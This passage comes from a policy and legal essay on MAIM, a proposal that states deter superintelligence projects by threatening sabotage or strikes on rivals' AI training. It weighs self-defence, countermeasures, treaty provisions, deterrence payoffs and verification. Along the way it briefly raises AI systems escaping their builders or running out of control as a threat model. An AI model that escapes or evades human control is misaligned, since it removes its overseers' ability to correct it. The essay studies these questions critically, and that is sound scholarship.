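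A missile strike on a building in another state is clearly a use of force and, at any serious scale, an armed attack. With Security Council authorisation blocked by the veto, the attacker would need a valid claim of self-defence. A strike meant as a punishment or a signal would not qualify. The International Court of Justice (1996), in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, noted that armed reprisals in peacetime "are considered to be unlawful". This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's idea that early escalations can serve as a message, because self-defence must be necessary to stop an attack, and a message seldom is.

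Even a valid claim of self-defence would not settle which buildings the attacker could hit. The Court held that force must satisfy both the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), written after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites, notes that a commercial data centre is not obviously a military object. It can become a lawful target if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action. A data centre running an army's targeting software would probably meet that test. One training a general-purpose model for a private company would be a much more doubtful target, and the attacker would have to rely on a military purpose that the model might have later. IAPS describes the MAIM prediction as extending to strikes on the energy infrastructure behind AI training, which could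 harm civilians even more.

| Rung | Use of force? | Armed attack? | Prohibited intervention? | Breach of sovereignty? | Reason the attacker could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No | No | Rarely, since it usually coerces nobody | Disputed | Usually none offered |
| Covert sabotage of a training run | Probably not, if nothing physical breaks | Very unlikely | Depends on the aim; more likely if announced | Yes for Germany or France; not on the British view | No rule forbids it |
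| Open cyberattack with physical damage | Probably | Depends on scale; the American threshold is lower | Probably | Yes, where states accept the rule | Self-defence |
| Strike on a data centre | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Self-defence, with a lawful target |

### Is building superintelligence an armed attack?

Self-defence is the only practical justification for the violent rungs, so the legal case for them depends heavily on Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". In the Charter's terms, they would have to show that the project is itself an armed attack or evidence that one is about to happen.

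The claim that the project is itself an armed attack is hard to sustain. Training a model uses no force against anybody, and Corn and Jensen think China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack or a use of force. Lubin finds that the law only weakly regulates even open preparation for war, whether by developing arms, placing forces and capabilities in advance, gathering intelligence, or training troops. Massing ammunition on a border might be an unlawful threat, but the rules on threats are underdeveloped. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers planning and preparing aggression, but sets a very high threshold. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict, and prosecutors have rarely pursued companies. If developing weapons is not generally an armed attack, developing a general-purpose AI system can hardly be one.

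Lubin thinks this gap is a serious fault. He imagines a drone fleet called Emberstrike, trained on battles in open countryside. When an army later sends it into a city, it flags people repairing rooftop antennas as threats, and its overloaded operators approve too many attacks. The fatal mistakes happened years earlier, in peacetime. An advocate of sabotage could make a similar argument, since the decisive errors in a superintelligence project might also come before anyone was hurt. But Lubin proposes new treaties and better interpretation of existing rules, which would restrain the builders without giving their rivals a right to attack them.

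The argument from imminence is stronger. The law requires an attack to be imminent largely to ensure that force is a last resort, which assumes that a defender who waits can still defend itself. That assumption might not hold for superintelligence, because the last chance to stop a system that could disarm every rival or escape its builders may come before the system is finished. On this reading, whether there will be a later chance to prevent the harm should matter more than how soon the harm would occur.

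This is a serious argument, and a rule written for armies may fit such a system badly. But Hendrycks and Khoja weaken it when they answer a different objection. David Abecassis had argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". Rivals would then also have plenty of time to negotiate, go to the Security Council or impose sanctions. Under Webster's test in the *Caroline* case, self-defence requires a necessity that leaves "no moment of deliberation". A slower recursion therefore makes MAIM more workable as deterrence but harder to justify as self-defence.

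The claim has other weaknesses. An imminent attack normally implies that somebody has decided to attack, and a state can build a powerful system without deciding to attack anyone. The same system may design drugs and write software, so its existence is weak evidence of its owner's plans. The builder may also be a private company, and under the general law of state responsibility a company's conduct is attributed to the state only in limited circumstances, for instance when the state directs or controls it. A government might not even know that its own laboratory had crossed a foreign state's red line.

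Loss of control is the weakest ground for claiming self-defence, because a laboratory about to have a catastrophic accident is not preparing to attack anyone. Some lawyers hold that an armed attack requires no hostile intent, so a runaway system that struck another country might count as one, but only after it had struck.

The claim is most plausible when a state runs the project, its government has announced hostile aims, there is good evidence that the system will soon be able to carry them out, and there is no time for any other response. None of the proposed triggers is that narrow. A doctrine based on intelligence recursion alone would treat the way research is done as proof of an intention to attack.

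### Countermeasures and necessity

A state that cannot show an armed attack might turn to countermeasures. These let it break an obligation to another state, without using force, to make that state stop acting unlawfully. This could excuse covert sabotage or a disruptive cyberattack that would otherwise be a prohibited intervention. Before responding, the injured state must generally demand that the other state stop, and a published doctrine could help meet that requirement.

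Countermeasures, however, must respond to a wrongful act, and training a model breaches no known rule of international law, however powerful the model. Corn and Jensen consider whether China's AI research might itself be a prohibited intervention in American affairs, which could permit countermeasures, and conclude that in most cases it is not. China's alleged theft of American technology, which Stokes cites, is a weak alternative basis. The legal status of such theft is contested, and countermeasures would have to aim at ending the theft and be proportionate to it. Wrecking a laboratory's largest project would be hard to defend on either count.

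A more inventive argument might borrow from environmental law. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice recognised a general obligation on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. By analogy, a government that let a laboratory run a system it could not control might be breaching a duty to other states. This seems the most promising way to establish a prior wrong, but it is untested. According to HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States*, which reports on a 2025 handbook for governments, states still disagree about whether they owe one another a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace and about whether cyber countermeasures are lawful.

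A state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility: the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state facing a foreign laboratory on the point of losing control of its system might have a real case. However, necessity cannot excuse aggression or any other breach of a rule from which states may not depart, so it could not excuse a missile strike. It is also unavailable to a state that contributed to the danger, which would make the plea harder for an American government whose own companies were racing to build the same technology. Necessity depends on particular facts and is usually pleaded after the event, so it is a poor basis for a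 general policy announced in advance.

### What a treaty would change

If a treaty limited AI development, training a model above the limit would breach it and give the other parties the prior wrong that countermeasures require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, goes further. Its Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware, when credible evidence shows that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the rules.

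The draft covers most of what the unilateral proposals leave out. Except in emergencies, a party must try sanctions and appeal to the Security Council before attacking. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. An Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and may act against a party that abused the article. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions or treat them as aggression.

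The draft also sets out steps to take before anyone attacks. The parties agree not to interfere with one another's satellites and other national means of verification, and not to hide prohibited work from them. A party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council may order an inspection, with access within 24 hours, but only by consensus. A wrongly suspected laboratory would therefore have a way to clear itself, which a unilateral doctrine does not offer. The draft does not require a party to wait for the council, but the timetable is short in the hope that states will choose to wait.

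Much of this could hold up legally for states that sign. Consent is one of the exceptions to the ban on force, although lawyers could argue about whether a state can consent years in advance to being bombed, and whether it can withdraw that consent. The treaty changes much less for states that stay out, because a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that did not join it. Yet Article XII also applies to non-parties and to parties that have withdrawn. Against them the drafters rely on Article 51 of the Charter and on precedent, so the earlier difficulty about armed attack applies again. For a non-signatory, the treaty would be a sabotage doctrine declared by a group of states.

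The draft cites precedents of unequal legal value. Security Council sanctions on Iran had clear legal authority, but Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 show what states have done without establishing whether it was lawful. The drafters defend spelling out the threat on the grounds that clarity strengthens deterrence and leaves room for safeguards against misuse. The safeguards are the stronger argument, because a secret understanding could not include a public statement of targets or a review.

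### Whether the announcement itself breaks the law

Publishing a doctrine can be unlawful even if no attack follows. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever permitted. Some states argued that merely possessing the weapons was an unlawful threat. In paragraph 47 of its 1996 opinion, the Court laid down a general test. A state may declare its readiness to use force if that use would be lawful, but if it would be unlawful, "the stated readiness to use it would be a threat prohibited" by Article 2(4).

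The Court said, for example, that a state may not threaten force to obtain another's territory, or to make it "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A government that declares it will bomb a rival's data centres unless the rival abandons a line of research comes very close to the second example. If the strike would be preventive, and so unlawful on the usual view, the government would breach the Charter by publishing the doctrine, even if it never carried out the strike.

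The Court added a similar rule for the conduct of war, that threatening to use weapons in a way that would violate humanitarian law also violates that law. A state with a sound claim of self-defence could therefore still make an unlawful threat by naming targets it is not allowed to attack, such as a commercial cloud site with no military role.

Publishing the doctrine could also give the rival a legal ground for countermeasures, which the announcing state lacks. Training a model breaches no known rule, so it does not justify countermeasures, but an unlawful threat would. The threatened state could take proportionate countermeasures, short of force, to get the threat withdrawn, and these might include sabotage.

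The usual reply is to cite nuclear deterrence. For decades the nuclear powers have publicly threatened destruction far beyond anything in MAIM, and other states have largely tolerated it. The Court declined to pronounce on the "policy of deterrence" and found no specific treaty ban on nuclear weapons. It also observed that some nuclear powers had reserved the right to use them even when joining regional treaties against them, without drawing objections. It concluded that it could not say definitively whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The argument for MAIM is also about survival, so this conclusion appears to fit it closely.

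The analogy fails, though, because nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, while a sabotage doctrine threatens a response to a research project. The Court described deterrence as seeking "to discourage military aggression", and the question it left open about survival concerned self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the same contrast, explaining that mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation, whereas under MAIM disruption comes first and is "not in response to an attack". They are defending MAIM against the charge that it lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work, but they give up their best legal comparison by doing so. An early commentary, *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, suggests that the majority may have been influenced by the hope that nuclear weapons would serve only to deter unlawful aggression, a rationale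 that would not help a state threatening to act first.

Other replies have more practical force. The opinion is advisory, not binding. The Court said that whether a signalled intention amounts to a threat depends on various factors, so a general statement that names no country might not count as one. Lubin cites a scholar who thinks the law on threats is not well developed beyond the most blatant cases, and states make threats fairly often without much legal consequence. A government could also promise to act "consistently with international law", which would probably keep the announcement lawful while leaving the rival unsure whether it included a strike.

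### How a declaration could change the law

A doctrine that is unlawful when published may later become lawful. Customary international law develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires or permits (*opinio juris*). A single declaration can't create a rule, but it is evidence of one state's legal view, and if that state later acts on it, the act counts as state practice. Whether the law changes depends largely on whether other states protest, copy the claim or say nothing.

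The Exeter Centre for International Law's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, which HaystackID reports on, draws on discussions with 46 states. It warns governments that others may read their silence as acceptance, leaving them bound by interpretations they never endorsed. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it noted that nobody had objected to the nuclear powers' reservations. If Washington published a sabotage doctrine and only Beijing objected, American lawyers would later cite every other state's silence as acceptance.

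In the dispute over cyber sovereignty, for example, Britain helped keep the question open by publishing its view. That was enough to preserve its own freedom to act, even though it did not win the argument.

A state that announces a doctrine of covert cyber sabotage may only need the legality of such sabotage to remain unsettled. The Court held that a weapon is illegal only if a rule prohibits it, not merely because no rule permits it. It also found that the nuclear powers' continuing attachment to deterrence had hampered the growth of a customary ban, despite yearly General Assembly resolutions backed by large majorities. A few powerful states could likewise hold back a rule against disrupting AI training by openly reserving the right to do it.

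The UN Charter already prohibits strikes, so the announcing state would need other states to accept a new exception. Most lawyers regard the core of the ban on force as a rule that only the international community as a whole can modify. Calling the strike self-defence would not avoid this, because the International Court of Justice reasoned in the Nicaragua case that a state which defends a breach by appealing to an exception within the rule tends to confirm the rule. American claims of a right to preventive self-defence after the attacks of September 2001 have not settled the matter. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026), an essay critical of recent American uses of force, describes those doctrines as contested but credits them as attempts to work within a legal framework. An AI doctrine would need wider acceptance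 than they received, including from many governments that have no superintelligence project to protect but have many data centres that another state might one day call a threat.

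## How an announcement could restrain rivals

A declared doctrine could work as a warning even if it is legally weak. A rival that hears it has to compare the consequences of crossing the line with those of holding back, and the announcing state can influence both.

### The promise inside a threat

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped the theory of deterrence, explained that a threat works only with a promise attached, which strategists call an assurance. A gunman who orders someone not to take another step must also convey that he will not shoot if they stop. Otherwise they have no reason to stop, and may as well run or grab the gun.

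Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, applies the idea to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others. He argues that leaders considering an attack compare it with living under the status quo, so anything that makes the status quo look worse makes an attack more attractive. His example is Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of desperation. Mueller writes about deterring attacks on AI projects, but the same reasoning applies to deterring the projects themselves.

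A hypothetical example shows how the assurance can determine the outcome. Suppose that a rival gains 100 if it finishes a project beyond the line and 30 if it finishes one within it. It loses 40 if another state sabotages either kind of project. With no declaration, it expects a 40% chance of sabotage either way, so its expected gain from crossing the line is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 40, or 44.

| What the rival believes | Chance of sabotage if it crosses | Chance of sabotage if it stays | Value of crossing | Value of staying | Choice |
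|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declaration | 40% | 40% | 44 | 2 | Cross |
| Threat and assurance | 80% | 10% | −12 | 23 | Stay |
| Threat only | 80% | 70% | −12 | −19 | Cross |

A rival that doubts the assurance takes the threat as seriously as one that believes the assurance, but it crosses the line anyway because holding back has become the worse of two bad options. If the rival's beliefs are accurate, the chance of an attack is 40% without a declaration, 10% when the rival believes both the threat and the assurance, and 80% when it believes only the threat.

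More generally, let *a* be the chance of sabotage if the rival crosses and *b* the chance if it stays. Crossing is worth 100 − 140*a* and staying is worth 30 − 70*b*, so the rival stays when *a* is greater than (1 + *b*)/2. Even if the rival is certain that staying will keep it safe (*b* = 0), *a* must be above 50%. Each ten-point increase in *b* raises that threshold by five points, so an 80% chance of sabotage for crossing no longer deters the rival once *b* reaches 60%.

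The example favours the doctrine in two ways. First, it sets the stakes low. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the MAIM paper describes them as total. If a project beyond the line were worth 1,000 rather than 100, a rival that put *b* at 10% would cross unless it thought sabotage about 94% likely. Second, sabotage may do less damage than the example assumes. Abecassis doubts it would do enough, because developers can restart a corrupted training run from the last good copy, and he estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If a sabotaged project finished late but was still worth 40, crossing would be worth 52 even with an 80% chance of sabotage, which is more than staying could be worth.

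Abecassis notes that governments are often risk-averse. Leaders might decline a gamble that would probably destroy a huge investment, even if the average payoff favoured taking it.

### Making the threat and the promise believable

An announcement is easy to make, so the rival has to decide whether to believe it. The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions credible. They can tie their hands, by making a commitment that voters or others will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs, by spending money up front on something such as mobilising troops. In his model, leaders who use either method don't bluff. They do better on average by tying their hands, but at a greater risk of war, because a leader who has promised to act finds it hard to back down.

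A published doctrine mostly ties hands, because it takes little effort to issue but embarrasses the government later if a rival crosses the line and nothing happens. Sinking costs is harder for a saboteur than for an army. A government can parade a division, but it can't show a rival the flaw it has found in a laboratory's network, because the laboratory would fix it. Slantchev, another political scientist, argues that military moves both tie hands and sink costs. Moving bombers within range of a rival's data centres would therefore be a more convincing signal than a document, though only for the most violent kind of attack.

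The threat may not have to be public. In Robert Trager's model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threat can convey information, in public or in private, even if making it requires no sacrifice. States know that a threat changes how others see them, which is dangerous, so they tend to make one only when they are sufficiently resolved. If so, a private message between governments could achieve much of what a published doctrine would. Trager also finds that war can break out because resolved states choose not to reveal their resolve. A state planning sabotage has a clear reason to stay silent, since a laboratory that expects an attack will tighten its security. A state that publishes the conditions under which it would attack gives up some surprise, and its rival might infer that it would rather deter than attack.

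Giving a legal reason probably adds little to a threat to attack. Self-defence is a right, and a state breaks no commitment by declining to use it. "If you do this, we may lawfully attack" leaves a state more room to do nothing than "if you do this, we will attack".

The legal reason could do more to strengthen the assurance that a rival who holds back will not be attacked. Suppose a government has told its allies and its own military lawyers that sabotage is lawful *only if* a rival begins fully autonomous AI research. Attacking a rival that has not done so would contradict the government's published position, and officials who opposed the attack could quote it. This is the most direct way a legal reason might restrain anyone, but it depends on the word "only". Without that word, the doctrine would not rule out attacks on other grounds.

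This restraint also depends on somebody noticing a breach. Mueller observes that some attacks on AI projects would need very small investments, and that a state has little reason to refrain from a cheap attack even if it will probably fail. Since cheap attacks are mostly deniable, a rival would have better reason to believe a promise not to bomb it than a promise not to hack it.

### What nuclear red lines left open

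Governments have had much more practice drawing lines around nuclear programmes than around AI projects. A state that wants to stop another from getting the bomb might forbid it to enrich uranium, to build a weapon or to test one. In *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017), the political scientists Altman and Miller examine what each line leaves the other state free to do, and how that state could advance its programme while limiting the punishment.

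Each possible red line for a nuclear program has a drawback. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but by then the state has a bomb. A ban on enrichment gives much earlier warning, but it forbids work that also has civilian uses, so the other state gives up more by complying and has a better case for refusing. A ban on building a weapon forbids the right thing, but outsiders may not see a violation.

The American and Israeli governments disagreed over where to draw the red line for Iran. According to Hymans and Gratias, President Obama's red line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Prime Minister Netanyahu's was the capability to make one. Netanyahu's position rested on a technical assumption, that having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb was practically equivalent to having the bomb. Anyone who thought the remaining steps were slow or visible could wait longer before acting.

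Governments are likely to disagree in a similar way over intelligence recursion. A government that expects a recursion to take months can draw its line at the recursion itself, but one that expects it to take days will want to draw the line at the ability to start one. That stricter line would cover many laboratories that never intended to start a recursion.

In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, James Lebovic (2016) argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to draw the line. He attributes this to a preference for tangible indicators, which had also drawn attention away from Soviet intentions during the Cold War. His warning applies to AI, where computing power is easier to measure than intentions. But a trigger based on a rival's intentions would leave even more to the attacker's judgement.

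### Whether AI allows a usable line

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line. The threatening state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly, and both its capability and its will to attack must be credible. The threatened harm must outweigh the likely gain, and the rival must act on that comparison. An announcement communicates the line clearly and may help to show will, but it cannot make a laboratory's work visible or sabotage effective. The list omits assurance, although Abecassis recommends research on it at the end of his essay.

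He thinks the main trouble with MAIM is the lines that would trigger an attack. Progress towards recursion is continuous, because each new model speeds up researchers a little more, so a rival can edge forward without ever taking a step that clearly justifies an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A laboratory can also approach recursion without aiming at it, since a better programming model is probably also better at AI research. Foreign spies would have to judge all this from a distance, and even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training by giving it tools and further instruction.

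*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, the line is a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable and visible in time to respond. Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent event in AI development. They add that developers might spread training across many sites or move it underground, and that even an open project might not reveal how dangerous its system was. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, similarly objects that rivals can't observe one another's AI development well and that sudden jumps in capability could catch them off guard, according to a summary in Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics.

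MAIM's defenders answer that recursion is a real and visible line. Abecassis quotes Hendrycks's description of it as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research, which "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". A defender of the MAIM paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that recursion deserves its own line because a few months' lead, which means little today, could open an enormous gap once AI systems did the research. On this view, starting a recursion is a bid for dominance, unlike ordinary progress.

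That is a good reason to fear recursion, but it doesn't show that outsiders could tell when one begins. Whether research is fully autonomous depends on how much the people in a building still do, which satellites can't detect. The line would also conflict with companies' declared plans. Hendrycks and Khoja, citing the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, say that most frontier AI companies intend to carry out a recursion. That makes it clear whom the doctrine concerns, but those companies would give up a great deal by not crossing the line.

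Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they do on premature attacks, that the race is to blame rather than MAIM. But a declared doctrine depends on the announcing state being able to tell whether the rival has crossed the line. In the example above, suppose the rival believes both the threat and the assurance, but the announcing state's spies misjudge which side of the line it is on some fraction *e* of the time. The chance of sabotage becomes 0.8 − 0.7*e* if the rival crosses and 0.1 + 0.7*e* if it doesn't. The rival stops complying once *e* passes about 24%.

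Abecassis also objects that a line drawn at recursion leaves almost no margin for error if the recursion is fast. Hendrycks and Khoja forecast a slower recursion, and suggest as a fallback that inspections and other transparency measures could let states commit to earlier lines with wider margins. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centres.

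Chip factories and large data centres are far easier to see than autonomous research, so drawing the line at them would solve much of the monitoring problem. But this early line would also forbid more harmless work, as a ban on uranium enrichment does. It would weaken the legal case for an attack too, because the further the trigger is from any harm, the harder it is to present the attack as a response to an imminent threat.

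A threshold set in computing power would also become outdated. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the need for huge data centres, so they expect deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it. A state would have to keep lowering its threshold to get the same protection.

### Vague lines and stated conditions

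Mueller gives one reason to agree with Hendrycks and Khoja that deterrence can work without a precise line. An explicit red line can make a threat more credible, but it may also let the rival safely come right up to the line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it well away. He adds that leaders dislike rigid commitments, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

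Delaney, in his analysis for IAPS, gives the example of NATO airspace. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before an allied country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that incursions would go unpunished. Abecassis cites American policy on Taiwan, which leaves the response uncertain although everyone understands that the forbidden act is an invasion. In both cases the rival has an obvious way to stay safe, by keeping its aircraft at home or by not invading, whereas an AI laboratory has no similarly clear limit to stay within.

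The payoff example shows why this matters if it includes a middle course, in which the rival works close to the line and gains 70 if it finishes. Each percentage is again the rival's estimate of the chance of sabotage, and the number after it is what that course is worth.

| Doctrine | Well inside the line | Close to the line | Beyond it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise line | 10%: 23 | 10%: 59 | 80%: −12 | Close to the line |
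| Vague line, with a clear safe area | 10%: 23 | 50%: 15 | 80%: −12 | Well inside |
| Vague line, with no clear safe area | 50%: −5 | 50%: 15 | 80%: −12 | Close to the line |

Ambiguity about what would trigger sabotage restrains a rival only if the rival knows that some work is safe. If it thinks that even modest work might attract sabotage, it may as well do the more valuable work. Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when states can't tell what their rivals' AI can do. A vague doctrine issued in that period would also leave them unsure what might provoke an attack.

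Vagueness weakens a legal justification more than it weakens a threat. A state that says an attack would be lawful self-defence is claiming that some condition makes it lawful. If the state doesn't name that condition, the rival can't show that it has complied, allies can't judge whether an attack was justified, and the state's own lawyers have no standard to hold ministers to. The state can avoid these problems and still be vague about its response by naming the condition and reserving the right to any lawful reply. If it leaves the condition vague, it has only signalled that it will offer a justification later. Yet vague wording is also the best protection against the charge that the announcement is itself an unlawful threat, so a cautious legal adviser might recommend the version that restrains the government least.

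Miles Brundage, formerly a policy lead at OpenAI, argues in the same collection for stating the condition for a threat. He sees a "critical distinction" between a pre-emptive strike and threatening a state that has violated well-defined safety and security standards. He argues that pre-emptive strikes become more likely partly because no such standards exist. But he means standards agreed by many states and enforced first through trade penalties, with security threats only in extreme cases. A doctrine written by one government would define the standards, but other states would not have agreed to them.

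As a compromise, a government could promise not to sabotage any project that stayed below a stated amount of computing power and admitted inspectors, while leaving its policy on other projects vague. Outsiders could then recognise an attack on a protected project as a breach, but they still could not tell whether an attack on any other project was justified.

Experience with Iran suggests a risk in Hendrycks and Khoja's plan to start with vague lines and clarify them in talks. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that the American, Israeli and other governments gravely damaged their credibility by repeatedly shifting their red lines. The risk would be smaller if both states agreed to a change, because each would know what the other now expected. A state that loosened its line after a rival had crossed it would weaken its threat, and one that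 tightened it after a rival had complied would weaken its assurance.

### Letting the other side look

Inspection would make almost every version of the doctrine work better, and under the MAIM proposal, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand it. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs a line it can monitor before it can make the threat, and it needs the threat to get the monitoring. A state could instead threaten sabotage if a rival refuses inspection, since a refusal is easy to see. This trigger would be clear to the rival, but it would provide almost no legal justification for sabotage, because refusing a foreign inspector breaks no general rule of international law.

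In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, explains why even willing states might struggle to agree on inspections. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance, without having to limit them. To check a declaration, an inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same facts would reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. States would therefore restrict access, which would leave doubts about compliance. Opponents at home would use these doubts to demand more intrusive checks, which would revive the fear of spying. Better AI analysis would help inspectors detect cheating, but also help them infer secrets from harmless data.

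A sabotage doctrine would make this worse, because the inspecting state would already have said that it might attack the site. It could use an inventory of the laboratory's chips and weak points to plan how to disable it.

Daley's history suggests that politics sets the standard of proof as much as engineering does. During the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each government was deciding how much doubt it would accept, and neither number came from a technical measurement. A state that published a standard of proof for sabotage would have to make the same judgement without the other side's agreement.

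His proposal also assumes, contrary to MAIM, that neither state expects a temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Under that condition, he argues, states will warn each other about training runs. If a lead could be decisive, the leader would gain by hiding it. MAIM justifies sabotage on the grounds that a lead in superintelligence could be decisive, but that same belief would make the leader reluctant to admit inspectors.

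Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspection exposes secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to mark military AI systems, for instance with distinctive hardware. Such marks could help a saboteur spare a rival's civilian services, but they would not identify a recursion, which is a way of doing research and need not involve a weapon. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because the real competition is over computing, chip factories, talent and energy. Daley's scheme avoids part of that objection, since it counts computing and caps nothing.

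### Whether the threatened attack would come

A rival also has to consider whether the other state fears its project enough to attack. Delaney's analysis assigns rough probabilities, with the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it would act forcefully enough to delay American work by at least six months, and if it acted, about a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

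The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they help show what an announcement could add. Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence rests partly on each side knowing how the other will respond, and that no such understanding exists for AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly think MAIM works only if the main powers already believe in it. An official Chinese doctrine would be strong evidence that Beijing does. If it made Washington certain of Delaney's first step, his total would rise from 25% to 36%. The doctrine might also make the other steps more likely, but China would still have to be willing to attack, and the United States would have to give way.

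China might never issue such a doctrine. Delaney notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. He and Mueller both suggest that Beijing might prefer to follow closely behind the United States, copying or stealing what it needs. A state with that plan would want American laboratories to keep working.

Fearon, in his chapter of the RAND collection, argues that a lagging state has little reason to attack a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining military dominance, because even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to go right without a realistic rehearsal, and the defender could respond with decoys, hidden weapons or bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities. North Korea is far poorer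 and weaker than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

If governments came to share this view, rivals would give up less by obeying a doctrine. Suppose that a project beyond the line were worth only 50 in the example above. A rival that trusted the assurance as before would hold back if it thought sabotage just over 30% likely. But the threat would also be harder to believe, because the announcing state would have less to fear from the project and so less reason to risk a war by attacking it. Mueller replies that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. A government that mistakenly thought a rival was about to escape nuclear deterrence might still attack, and stating that belief publicly would at least give the rival a chance to correct it.

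American hints of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack also weaken the argument for ambiguity that relies on them. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American AI. If the threat is as effective as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, it protects American data centres as well as the power grid. Any nuclear power could make a similar threat, so a sabotage doctrine might restrain states without nuclear weapons more easily than it would restrain the United States or China.

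## How an announcement could make attacks easier

A doctrine that a rival believes also changes the position of the government that announced it. Without a doctrine, a leader who wants to attack has to find a legal reason in the middle of a crisis, win over allies and military lawyers within days, and take the blame if they refuse. A published doctrine does much of this work in advance. It could lead to extra attacks in four ways:

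- A ready-made reason lowers the political cost of striking.
- A loosely worded trigger covers doubtful cases as well as clear ones.
- A public commitment pushes a leader to strike in order to save face.
- Other states copy the claim and use it for attacks of their own.

Any of these could make an attack easier to order years later, even if the government published its doctrine hoping never to use it.

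### How a ban on war can permit wars

The UN Charter's rules on force were written to prevent it, but the political scientist Ian Hurd (2016) argues in *The permissive power of the ban on war* that they both prevent and encourage it. Before the twentieth century, a sovereign might go to war over an unpaid debt, a border raid or a disputed throne, and defend the decision in political terms. The Charter outlawed such wars, but its exception for self-defence gave legal standing to wars fought for security. Governments responded by describing nearly all their wars as defensive, and in many conflicts both sides do so.

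The self-defence exception has also grown, although nobody has amended the text. In 1945 an American delegate, Harold Stassen, explained that the drafters had deliberately left out any right to act before an armed attack. Governments and lawyers brought that right back, partly through the word "inherent" and partly by arguing that a literal ban would be unworkable. The exception has come to cover some force used after an attack is over, too. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya about ten days after an attack on a Berlin disco and called this self-defence.

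States have also widened the "self" in self-defence to include citizens abroad, as when Israel raided Entebbe airport in Uganda to free hostages. During the Cold War, both superpowers also claimed self-defence when they used force to install or protect friendly governments. On Hurd's reading, a threat to a state's interests now justifies self-defence, where the Charter requires an "armed attack".

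This history gives reason to doubt that careful drafting would restrain a sabotage doctrine. The trigger "if an armed attack occurs" is fairly exact, more so than any in the AI proposals, yet many governments stretched it over decades. A single government could reinterpret its own doctrine much faster, since no other state has to agree.

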